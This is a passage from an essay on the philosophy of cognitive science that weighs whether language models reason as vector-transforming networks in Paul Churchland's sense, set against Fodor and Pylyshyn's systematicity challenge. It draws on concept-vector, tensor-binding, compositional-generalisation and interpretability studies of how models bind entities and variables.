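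Brown has to show that language models resemble the networks of 1986. He lists the advances since then: deep learning in 2012, two new kinds of generative model in 2014 and 2015, and the transformer in 2017. He grants that these made networks far more capable but calls them "mostly insignificant from a philosophical point of view". The models still represent things through layers of units joined by weights, which is what Churchland's account was about. Brown expects some of the account's finer details to need changing.

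Another difference is that Churchland's networks usually received images or sounds, while a language model receives text. Brown replies that a network can map any domain that has patterns. Large collections of text have patterns, so a network trained on them should develop maps of those patterns. People put much of what they know into writing, so the maps should also capture something about the world.

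Brown then turns to critics who deny that language models think. Some say the models do not reason, because reasoning is an orderly, sentence-like process that follows logical norms. Others say the models know nothing, because knowledge requires a model of the world, which they lack. Brown thinks both groups often rely on folk psychology, or on philosophy that ignores how brains work. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors in a space "that maps the relevant cognitive realm", and this space is itself the world model. A language model would then reason and have a model of the world.

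Pretraining supports this case more than Brown claims. Each passage of text supplies its own correct answer, as each photograph did for Cottrell's face network, and the task is always to continue an incomplete pattern. This is close to vector completion, Churchland's model of inference.

Brown's conclusion is conditional, and he ends by allowing that Churchland's views may not survive closer scrutiny. His points about the history of the theory, the layers and the text support the modest claim that one can usefully describe a language model in terms of maps, regions and completion. They show that this process is reasoning only if Churchland is right to identify reasoning with vector transformation. The diagnosis of the critics does not establish that identification either. It removes one bad reason for denying that models reason, but some critics have other reasons. For example, someone who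 doubts that a model reasons because it fails when a puzzle is reworded is relying on its behaviour and needs no theory about sentences in the head.

### Human concepts as vectors

The complaint that a language model "only" transforms vectors would lose much of its force if people did the same. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that human concepts are vectors. Psychologists have good evidence for several theories of concepts that seem to conflict, because concepts behave sometimes like typical examples, sometimes like definitions and sometimes like parts of a theory. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors with thousands of dimensions could behave in all these ways. Their claim is about how the mind represents concepts, and they leave open how the numbers in the vectors would correspond to nerve cells.

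The idea goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard, whose method, multidimensional scaling, places items in a space so that the distances between them match people's judgments of how alike they are. When people judge the similarity of pairs of colours, the method arranges the colours in a circle. The information lies in the relations between the points, so a single coordinate means nothing alone.

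Distance explains typicality in the way Churchland proposed. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a goose is. They also treat some even numbers as better examples than others, although "even number" has a strict definition.

Relations are harder. The thought that lightning caused a fire has the same ingredients as the thought that a fire caused lightning, so a system must record which item plays which part. Linking items in this way is called binding, and Piantadosi and colleagues explain how designs known as vector symbolic architectures achieve it by arithmetic. Their example concerns the home states of American presidents. With only four dimensions, let the vectors be

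Virginia = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Washington = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stores the fact that Washington came from Virginia. To find where Washington came from, one divides this vector by Washington's, again entry by entry, and gets (1, −1, 1, −1), the vector for Virginia.

One vector can store several such facts. Suppose the system adds the product of the vectors for Texas and Lyndon Johnson to the first product. Dividing the sum by Johnson's vector gives Texas plus a remainder from the fact about Washington. In four dimensions, the remainder could obscure the answer. But if every vector has 10,000 entries, chosen at random from 1 and −1, the result's cosine is about 0.71 with Texas and typically within about 0.01 of zero with any unrelated vector, so the system can easily pick out Texas. Multiplication ignores order, so to distinguish "lightning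 caused fire" from "fire caused lightning", the system can shuffle the entries of one vector in a fixed way before multiplying.

For theories and procedures, Piantadosi and colleagues use an idea from logic that they call Church encoding, in which one system's operations imitate another's. A computer without fractions can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two of them by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

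Adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (5, 6), just as 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because the rules treat it as one. In the same way, a vector could stand for "electron" because of how it interacts with the vectors for "charge" and "nucleus".

The remaining properties involve language. Words, phrases and sentences can all have vectors in the same space, so a system can go from the word "ravioli" to its definition or back. It can also form a concept on the spot, such as things to give someone who has just published a book. Piantadosi and colleagues informally tried this on language models, whose suggestions included a personalised pen and literary-themed jewellery.

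These demonstrations come from different systems, and their requirements conflict. The binding example works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, whereas typicality requires "robin" and "sparrow" to have similar vectors. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the mind may transform a shared vector differently for each task, but they leave combining these methods to future work. They make a good case that each task can be done with vectors, but a weaker one that people do them all with a single set of vectors.

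Piantadosi and colleagues' theory is also more compatible with symbols than Churchland's. Vector symbolic architectures can encode trees, logical formulas and entire programming languages, and the researchers propose using vectors to unite the older theories, including the symbolic ones. This supports Brown against anyone who thinks that a system made of vectors cannot have structured thoughts. It does not support the strongest reading of Churchland, on which there is no sentence-like structure.

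### From the 1980s networks to the transformer

Brown says little about how a transformer works, so his claim that the differences are insignificant needs checking. The most basic difference is the number of vectors. Churchland's networks have one activation vector per layer, but a transformer has one per token in each layer. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the 2017 model has 20 vectors of 512 numbers at every layer. One can join them into a single vector of 10,240 numbers, and *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (Muller, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski, 2024) refers to one long "encoding vector". But each new token adds 512 dimensions, so the text as a whole has no fixed activation space.

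Every token's vector lies in the same 512-dimensional space, which is enough for Churchland's theory of concepts, because a region of that space can represent dogs whichever token's vector falls in it. His picture of a thought as a single position fits less well. In "The dog chased the cat", information about the dog and about the cat may be in different vectors, so the representation looks more like an arrangement of parts than a single point.

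Attention makes the effect of one token on another depend on the text. Suppose a token attends to two others, whose value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If its query gives them scores of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted sum of the vectors is about (0.88, 0.12). If the scores are reversed in another text, the sum is about (0.12, 0.88).

Churchland's account can accommodate attention. The tables that produce the queries, keys and values are fixed after training, so the attention layer is still a fixed function from one set of vectors to another, though more complicated than f(Wx + b). The network's knowledge is still in its weights. Attention also produces the kind of context-dependence that Churchland wanted, whereas a symbol in a classical system is the same wherever it occurs. A proof that transformers can compute a very wide class of functions requires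 the word "I" to have different vectors in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", as Veres (2022) points out in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*.

Attention can carry information from one place in a text to another according to a learned relation, as when it links a pronoun to the noun it stands for. The two words need not be similar in meaning, so this does not resemble comparison with a prototype. According to Muller and colleagues, a transformer without attention would be an ordinary feedforward network with limited capabilities. An account based only on regions and distances would therefore leave out much of what makes a transformer work.

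Superposition further complicates the idea of prototype regions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that language models use it to represent far more features than they have units, by giving the features overlapping directions in the activation space. If a feature has the direction v, its strength in the activation vector h is the dot product v · h. A vector can be strong in several directions at once, so it can represent, for example, a dog, a plural and a French word together.

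A direction defines a region, the set of points where v · h is greater than some threshold, but this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary and has no centre. Moving further along a direction always makes the feature stronger, whereas if a concept is a prototype region, the best example lies in the middle and moving away from it in any direction produces a worse one. Brown's description of the face network includes both patterns, with prototypical male and female faces as attractors and exaggerated ones at the extremes. Churchland's general claim that concepts have a geometry still holds if concepts are directions, but his specific proposal about their shape may need revision.

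### Feedback through text

Churchland used recurrence to explain trains of thought, the reinterpretation of old ideas and even consciousness. Antikythera's *Ourselves* describes feedforward networks, which lack recurrence, as "timeless and memoryless" because they process each input independently of the others. A single run of a transformer is feedforward in this sense. The signal passes through each layer once, rather than circulating until it settles into a stable pattern, so the "basins of attraction" in Churchland's later theory have no literal counterpart within one run.

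When a transformer generates text, each sampled token becomes part of its next input. This makes it a recurrent network on a broad definition, which covers any network that uses some or all of its own output as input. Brown therefore says that transformers perform some of the functions Churchland assigned to recurrent networks, though in a less biologically realistic way.

However, this feedback carries very little information. In DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the vector behind each prediction has thousands of entries, but the choice of one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, the equivalent of 17 yes-or-no answers. Attention also lets later tokens draw on the vectors of earlier ones, but it passes information only from lower layers to higher ones. The tenth layer can use what the ninth layer computed for an earlier token, but not what the fiftieth did. In a standard transformer,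 a result from the upper layers can therefore get back to the lower ones only as a word or piece of a word.

This difference affects Churchland's claims, because he gave language only a supporting part in thought. When a model writes a chain of thought, its path through activation space repeatedly goes through language. The model still uses vectors to compute each token, but the sentences it writes are part of the process that produces the answer. This process is closer to Dennett's view of the human mind than to Churchland's.

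His distinction between slow and fast learning applies to language models more easily. An unusual instruction or a few examples in the prompt can make a model treat a familiar subject in a new way while its weights stay fixed. This resembles Churchland's second, faster level of learning, which a review of *Plato's Camera* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes as the "redeployment of existing conceptual frameworks to new domains". Language models do this through attention to the text, whereas Churchland attributes it to recurrent connections.

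### Learning about the world from text

Churchland thought sentences were poor representations. In 1981 he imagined a future science in which a sentence that someone sincerely asserts is a one-dimensional projection of a much richer brain state. Like a shadow on a wall, the sentence carries some information about its source but leaves out most of the structure. A language model trained on text has only these projections to learn from.

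Brown accepts this consequence. He says that the models' knowledge of the world is second-hand and that Churchland's work gives reasons to criticise them as well as to take them seriously. The face network's map could be accurate because its photographs were a reasonable sample of faces. A collection of texts is a sample of what people chose to write down, and people seldom record what everyone can see. Training on text could therefore produce a good map of what people say but leave large gaps where people had no need to say anything.

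How serious the gaps are is an empirical question, and the early evidence was more favourable than the image of shadows suggests. Piantadosi and colleagues report a study in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, judged the similarity of words for colours, tastes, pitches and other sensations. Its judgments agreed closely with people's, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour circle and the spiral arrangement of musical pitch from the model's judgments. Written text evidently contains enough of the structure of colour for a model to reproduce it. The study tested the model's answers, however, and does not show whether models rely on such maps internally.

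Some models now also learn from images. Piantadosi and colleagues describe CLIP, an OpenAI system that places pictures and their captions in a shared vector space. Such a system is more like the networks Churchland discussed, and the objection about second-hand knowledge applies to it less. That objection does not count against the claim that thinking is vector transformation, since a network can transform vectors well and still have a poor map of the world.

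### Brains, transformers and what success shows

Brown's argument does not require transformers to resemble brains, but the resemblance matters to Churchland's larger ambition of explaining human thought. At the level of cells, the resemblance is slight. The neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov told Quanta Magazine, for *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that artificial networks are "huge simplifications". The historian of science Matthew Cobb called the 1943 model of the nerve cell from which they descend "complete rubbish".

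Muller and colleagues look for a resemblance between what transformers and brains compute. A transformer processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, whereas the brain receives speech one word at a time. Older recurrent networks also received words one at a time, and they had difficulty linking words that were far apart. If the transformer's advantage comes from having the whole sequence available at once, the brain would need some way to keep the recent past available in its present activity.

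Their candidate is the travelling wave. When a small spot of light appears, activity spreads across a monkey's visual cortex from the point that corresponds to the spot. The centre of the wave indicates where the light appeared, and the distance the wave has covered indicates how long ago, because these waves travel within a known range of speeds. Three flashes in the order 1, 2, 3 leave a different pattern from the same flashes in the order 1, 3, 2. Fewer than 1% of the cells in an area fire as a wave passes, so the waves need not drown out new signals.

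The waves could thus turn a sequence in time into a pattern in space, as a transformer's input does. If they do, researchers should be able to reconstruct earlier stimuli from the current activity of a large group of cells, and Muller and colleagues propose this as a test. The analogy is incomplete, because a wave mixes signals according to distance and delay, while attention selects them by their content. Muller and colleagues offer only tentative ideas about how the brain might select signals this way, such as loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help organise sequences of action. For Churchland's purposes, the proposal is a hypothesis about how brains might do something transformers do well, and the evidence for it comes mainly from vision.

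The success of language models provides a more indirect argument about the mind. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, recalls that Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of the language of thought, doubted that cognitive science would ever explain general reasoning. What a person concludes next may depend on anything else the person knows, and Fodor saw no way for a computational theory to handle that. Language models now reason about almost any subject. Sripada thinks the models and people probably rely on some of the same principles, and adds that researchers can inspect, damage and retrain a model to find out whether they do. Churchland's theory seems well placed to solve Fodor's problem, since a network applies what it has learned through its weights, without searching through stored sentences.

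*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) likewise holds that deep networks have brought the connectionist programme "to fruition" by overcoming in practice many limits that critics had thought inherent. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out, however, that the successes came from networks with many layers and particular designs, such as the transformer, and not from neural networks in general. The networks of 1986 also transformed vectors, but they could not hold a conversation. Brown may be right that Churchland's vocabulary applies to both kinds of network, but in that case it does not explain why the newer ones succeed.

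Veres argues that a language model's fluent English does not show that English has no symbolic rules. Language models also write working computer code, and programming languages have an explicit grammar made of such rules. If fluent English showed that English has no rules, fluent code would show the same about programming languages, which is absurd. This is a good argument against inferring from a model's output that the domain has no rules. But it does not show that the network itself uses the rules, so it does not count against Churchland's view of what happens inside the network.

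Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin are wary of the step from models to minds for a more general reason. Their 2023 paper, *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, examines how researchers move from a model's performance on a task to claims about the mind and brain. We would expect a model to match human behaviour well if people think as it does, but it can also do so if they don't, because two systems can produce the same answers by different processes.

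Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, add that the field's standards have changed. In classical connectionism, which they date to before about 2010, researchers built networks to work out what their theories implied, and the leading connectionist James McClelland warned that a good fit never proves that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists often treat prediction as the goal, and some say that understanding a phenomenon means, first of all, predicting the data. Churchland used his networks in the classical way. He valued the sonar network less for its score than for showing what a concept might be. Brown's claim of continuity is about the machinery, so it is compatible with Guest and Martin's account. But someone who cites the performance of current models as evidence for Churchland is using the modern standard, under which a model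 can do very well without anyone knowing which theory it supports.

### Untrained networks also transform vectors

The simplest objection to Brown's conclusion is that it makes reasoning far too common. If transforming vectors is all it takes to reason, then a network with random weights reasons before any training, and so does a program that brightens a photograph, since both turn input vectors into output vectors.

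Brown's wording contains a reply, since he requires a space that "maps the relevant cognitive realm". A transformation would then count only if training has arranged the space so that its distances and regions match differences in some domain. With its trained weights, the two-unit layer from the prototype regions example turns (0.9, 0.2), an example of category A, into (1.6, 0), and turns (0.2, 0.9), an example of category B, into (0, 1.6). If all four weights were 1, both inputs would become (1.1, 1.1). The layer would still transform vectors, but it would lose the distinction between A and B.

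Most random weights do less damage than these. A large random layer tends to keep similar inputs near one another, so an untrained network that receives photographs already has some useful structure in its space, which comes from the photographs themselves. The reply is stronger for language models. Their token embeddings also start out random, and two random vectors of that size are almost at right angles, so "Tuesday" begins no closer to "Thursday" than to "coffee". Any closeness that the embeddings have afterwards comes from training. That closeness also affects what the network does, because similar vectors will have "very similar causal effects" on other vectors, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write in a passage that Veres quotes.

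Training alone does not make a network's space a map either. A large network trained to memorise arbitrary labels for a set of pictures will have a space that reflects the labels without mapping anything in the world. The reply therefore depends on what "maps" means. Its defender has to say when a space maps one domain and not another, and whether the network must use the map.

A network may have and use a good map without reasoning. For example, the activation space of a network trained to forecast the weather may reflect real differences between storms and calm days, and the network transforms a description of today's atmosphere into an accurate description of tomorrow's. Few people would say that it reasons about the weather. A defender of Churchland can either accept that it reasons and treat people's reluctance to say so as another product of folk psychology, or add a condition for reasoning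 that a language model meets and the forecaster doesn't.

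## The rival view that thought needs sentence-like structure

Defenders of the language of thought hold that a thought has parts, that the same parts recur in other thoughts, and that reasoning depends on how the parts fit together. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the classic statement of this view, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this structure and so cannot explain thought, except by imitating a system that has it.

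### What the hypothesis claims

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a "classical" model of the mind by two claims. First, some representations are simple and others are made of simpler ones, and the meaning of a complex representation depends only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Philosophers call this dependence compositionality. Second, processes must respond to the form of a representation. For example, an operation that takes anything of the form "P and Q" and produces P will turn "A and B" into A. It will also turn the much longer "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "A or B or C".

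They mean both claims literally. The parts of a thought must correspond to physical structures in the brain, and those structures must cause what happens next. A system does not qualify if an observer could describe it in sentences but some other property of its states causes what it does.

The hypothesis does not require the mind to store explicit rules, perform one operation at a time or have a central controller. It also does not claim that people think in English. In *Plato's Camera*, Churchland attributed to Fodor the view that inner sentences are "hidden, inward versions" of public ones. Peter Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie called this a misunderstanding in their 2012 review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Fodor's inner representations resemble language only in that their parts contribute to the meaning of the whole in a regular way. Much of the evidence offered for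 them comes from animals, so Churchland's observation that animals think without speech does not count against the hypothesis.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show what networks lack by comparing two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which one unit is labeled "A and B", another is labeled "A", and a connection lets the first excite the second. The second machine writes symbols on a tape, and it writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, but the unit labeled "A and B" has no such part, and swapping the labels would not change what the network does. The network would need new units and a new connection to infer C from "C and D", which the tape machine can already do.

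Spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it sentence-like structure. Each unit contributes a number to the activation vector, but sentence-like structure requires parts that have meanings of their own, and a pattern across 4,000 units can still be a single symbol without meaningful parts.

### The dilemma

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and they think it is a feature of thought in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives further examples. Anyone who can infer P from "P and (Q and R)" can also infer it from "P and Q", and anyone who can learn to prefer a red cube to a green square can also learn to prefer a green cube to a red square.

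The classical explanation is that someone who can think that John loves Mary has representations of John, Mary and loving, and a way of combining them. They need nothing else to think that Mary loves John.

Networks can be systematic too, but a programmer can also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", as Fodor and Brian McLaughlin emphasised in 1990. So the fact that the brain is a network does not explain why human thought is systematic. If someone designed a network that had to be systematic, because its states contained reusable parts and its operations responded to them, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say it was a classical machine built out of units and weights. Connectionists therefore either cannot explain systematicity, or explain it by implementing a language of thought and so, as *Systematicity redux* puts it, fail to offer an alternative. On these terms,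 Churchland could keep his theory only as an account of the brain's hardware.

The argument concerns explanation, so a network that behaved perfectly would not automatically refute it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) make this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language, and a speaker who used the list would make no mistakes. But if every speaker knew all four sentences, the list would not explain why no speaker knows only three.

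*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts the philosopher Gareth Evans's proposal for telling apart two kinds of speaker. Their language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while the other has learned 100 separate meanings, and they agree about every sentence. Both then learn a new name, z, from the single sentence "Fz". Only the speaker with the rule should immediately understand "Gz" and "Hz". Many tests of neural networks now work this way, using combinations that were left out of the training data.

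### Do classical systems guarantee systematicity?

Several philosophers replied that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a grammar in which "John" may come only before the verb and "Mary" only after it. A system with this grammar combines symbols according to rules, but it cannot represent "Mary loves John" even though it can represent "John loves Mary".

Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that unsystematic classical systems are possible but point out that they need an extra restriction, because a classical system is systematic by default. They think a network, by contrast, needs extra work to become systematic. This is a fair point about simplicity, but it weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument, which was that networks permit unsystematic minds. If classical systems also permit such minds and only make them more complicated, a connectionist can look for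 a design or a kind of training that does the same in networks.

David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the argument appears to apply to every neural network, including those that implement a classical machine. The brain is a neural network, so the argument would imply that human thought could not be systematic, yet it starts from the premise that human thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that they explicitly allowed for implementation and were criticising only networks with no classical description at a higher level. This answer avoids the contradiction, but it means that nobody can dismiss a network merely because it consists of units and weights. One has to check whether the particular network's states have parts.

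Many connectionists had never meant to do without structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case assumed connectionists rejected structure, although researchers had tried many times to build structured representations in networks.

### Binding "John loves Mary" with tensor products

The best-known attempt is by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. His method uses a "filler" vector for each word and a "role" vector for each place in the sentence. For example, let

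John = (2, 1), Mary = (1, 3)

lover = (1, 1), beloved = (1, −1)

Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. This operation is called the tensor product, written ⊗.

John ⊗ lover = (2, 2, 1, 1)

Mary ⊗ beloved = (1, −1, 3, −3)

The sum of the two, (3, 1, 4, −2), represents "John loves Mary". Swapping the roles gives (3, −1, 4, 2), which represents "Mary loves John". A fuller version would also give the verb a role, which would require longer role vectors.

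To find the lover, one takes the dot product of the lover vector with each half of the sentence vector and divides by 2, the lover vector's dot product with itself. The halves (3, 1) and (4, −2) give 4/2 = 2 and 2/2 = 1, so the answer is (2, 1), or John. The same calculation with the beloved vector gives (1, 3), or Mary. The method recovers both exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles.

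The vectors for the two sentences differ only in the signs of the second and fourth entries. Flipping those signs turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", and it swaps the roles in the same way for any other pair of people. The flip is a single multiplication by a fixed table of weights, like Wx in a basic layer, and it exchanges the lover and the beloved without extracting either of them.

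Whether such a vector counts as a sentence in the language of thought depends on how strictly one reads the hypothesis. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an influential test, under which producing a sentence-like representation must also produce its parts. Writing "John loves Mary" includes writing "John", but the vector (3, 1, 4, −2) does not contain (2, 1) as a part. Fodor and Pylyshyn are equally strict in their main text, where they require "A and B" to literally contain "A". In a footnote, however, they require only that some physical relation encode the combination of the parts, and that the same relation be used again when the combination becomes part of something larger. The tensor product appears to meet this looser requirement.

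But the vectors it produces grow quickly with each level of nesting. If fillers and roles have n entries each, a bound pair has n², and binding that pair to a role in a larger sentence produces n³. When n is 512, these are about 262,000 and 134 million entries. Gayler explains in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* that this growth made the method impractical. The vector symbolic architectures that Piantadosi and colleagues use are successors that keep every vector the same length.

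Gayler also describes a problem for the simplest versions of these systems. Suppose that a system represents a little star by multiplying the vectors for "little" and "star", and a red star in the same way. Adding the results gives

little × star + red × star = (little + red) × star

This could equally well represent one star that is both little and red. To avoid this ambiguity, Gayler gives each object an additional vector that serves as its identity and binds the object's properties to that vector.

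In all these systems, people designed the roles and the binding operation. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky himself accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. Churchland's networks learn their own representations, so for him it matters more whether training can produce such structure without a designer.

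### Remembering a single event

Memories that people form on a single occasion, such as where a friend keeps the spare key, fit poorly into Churchland's scheme of slow and fast learning. Carruthers and Ritchie argue that he needs structured representations to explain them. In their main example, someone remembers three red tomatoes falling on the kitchen floor and smashing.

They think this memory must consist of lasting links between regions of different spaces: the region for red in the colour space, for tomatoes in the space of fruit and vegetables, for three in a space of quantities and for the kitchen in a space of locations. Activity in one region then tends to activate the others. The linked regions form a discrete memory with parts that also occur in other memories. They treat remembered facts, such as where a colleague lives, the same way and call such a memory "a sentence in the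 language of thought, no less!"

Churchland can partly answer this objection, because recovering a whole event from one of its parts is vector completion, extended over several maps. But the links between the parts have to be more than associations. Associations among red, green, tomato and pepper would be the same whether a red tomato and a green pepper fell or a green tomato and a red pepper. Remembering the event correctly requires pairing each colour with the right vegetable. The example of three red tomatoes hides this difficulty, so the objection is stronger than originally presented. It still supports only the classical claim about representations. The claim about processes needs separate evidence that later thinking depends on how the parts of the memory fit together.

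The review also mentions animals that learn from a single experience. A bee learns the direction and distance of nectar by observing one dance, and a baboon that overhears one fight can learn that two families have changed rank. It matters which family won, so a bare association between the two families would not be enough.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Tests of the kind Evans proposed have given mixed results. Millière and Buckner distinguish putting a known word into a familiar structure from producing a structure that was not in the training data. On artificial benchmarks, standard transformers were nearly perfect at the first task but failed almost completely at the second, for instance when the test sentences had more deeply nested phrases than the training sentences. Later research traced part of the failure to quirks in the notation the benchmarks used for meanings, and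 removing them improved the results considerably.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni wrote in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used small invented languages in which strings of made-up words stand for rows of coloured discs. In each language, four words name colours and three "function words" repeat or rearrange the discs that neighbouring words stand for. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs.

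Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a large number of these languages. Each input contained a new string and several examples from the same language with their meanings, and the model had to work out the new string's meaning from the examples. It could not memorise a vocabulary, because word meanings changed from one language to the next. In the test languages, one colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the new string combined it with function words. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, since the model learns how to learn a language. Millière and Buckner report that the trained model was as accurate as people on such tasks and made some of their characteristic mistakes.

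Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni had described as "perfectly systematic". They kept the examples the same, generated 100 new test strings at random and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The model interpreted 51 of the strings correctly under all assignments, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

The model often failed on a phrase that closely resembles one it could interpret. In the test languages, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps what comes before and after it. In the example below, blue is the colour that the model has been shown only on its own. Lake and Baroni had found that the model could interpret "blue surround blue after blue thrice". With "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red, it was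 right for 46% of the assignments, or 70% counting a different grouping of the words as correct. Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own, and was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. Changing the order of the examples raised these figures but did not remove the differences.

The model was also limited to the kinds of rule it had practised. All the rules in training produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn a word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new model without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat four times, although it had practised with three and five.

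These results are strong evidence that this model had not learned a general operation for repeating. They do not justify the paper's broader conclusion that current networks of a generic design fail to behave systematically, because the experiments examined small models trained on one task. Goodale and Mascarenhas also cite GPT-4's accuracy of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. They also did not test people on the new strings. They expect people would do better, which is likely for the missing four but less certain for the longer strings.

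They also object, more basically, that Lake and Baroni never explained why their model should be systematic at all. One possible explanation is training. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on text works as a kind of meta-learning. A model that learned every combination of words separately would often fail on new text, so training would favour models that reuse what they have learned about each word. This would explain why systematic models are common, but it wouldn't show that unsystematic ones are impossible. It would also explain the limits that Goodale and Mascarenhas found, because training favours reuse only as far as the training examples require it.

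### Tags that bind names to countries

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model's states have parts. Suppose a user tells a model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand. It cannot have learned this connection from its training data, so the connection must be somewhere in its activations.

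Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for it mainly in a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion weights. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag works like a cloakroom ticket, which matches a coat to its owner and has nothing to do with what either looks like. In vector terms, the activations at a name or country in pair number k would be

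f(word) + b(k)

where f(word) represents the person or country and b(k) is the tag for the pair. (Names and countries have different tag vectors, which the model matches by pair.)

They tested this with interventions, changes made to a network's activations to see how its output changes. They estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over many prompts with different names and countries. They added this difference to the activations for one country and subtracted it from the activations for the other. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of questions answered in line with the original text.

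| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, so the scores in the last row are near-perfect, as the hypothesis predicts. Those scores also show that the interventions did not simply damage the model. Adding random vectors instead of the estimated differences left accuracy at 97% or higher.

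In other experiments, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for France with those for another country taken from a different prompt, and the model assigned the new country to Alice. It made almost no difference when they changed the word-order information to swap the positions of the two names. Every sufficiently large model they examined in the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and tags from one task worked in others. The tags also have a geometry, since the model is worse at telling two pairs apart when their tags are close together.

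A vector for the word plus a vector for the pair is a representation with two meaningful parts, and the model's answer depends on both. The tags serve the same function as Gayler's identity vectors, although nobody designed them. Models also use other methods. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task on which a model bound the items directly, without tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks and found a mixture of three mechanisms. One finds an item by its position in the list, which works well near the beginning and end but becomes diffuse and unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly.

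A conventional computer program retrieves the fifth item in a list of ten as reliably as the first. A model that relies partly on an imprecise representation of position should sometimes confuse neighbouring items. We would expect such errors on Churchland's account, but a description of the model purely in terms of variables and values would leave them out.

### A network that learns to follow variables

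These studies examined models that had already been trained. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to observe how binding develops. They trained the network, which had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that give a variable a value, such as b = 8, or set it equal to an earlier variable, such as q = b and z = q. The last line names one variable, and the network has to give its value. To find z, it has to trace z to q, q to b and b to 8, ignoring the irrelevant lines. These chains were between one and four steps long.

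At first the network learned only that the answer is always a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network began to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose to 99%, and it finally exceeded 99.9% on programs the network had not been trained on.

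To trace the network's final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the network on the altered program and copied selected activations into a run on the original. If the network then output the new number, those activations carried the value. This let them follow the value line by line along the chain as it moved through the middle layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each chain length.

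They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a feature off a network's activations, to find the number and the variable name within the activation vectors. Using the probes, they selected 10 directions that carried information about the number and 26 that carried information about the name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. The network thus stored the name and the number in largely separate parts of one vector, much as each location in a computer's memory has an address and a content.

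The network kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually still sent the first number straight to the end of the program, and the general method overrode this only when necessary. Two networks could therefore give the same answers even if one follows every chain and the other follows only those for which the shortcut fails.

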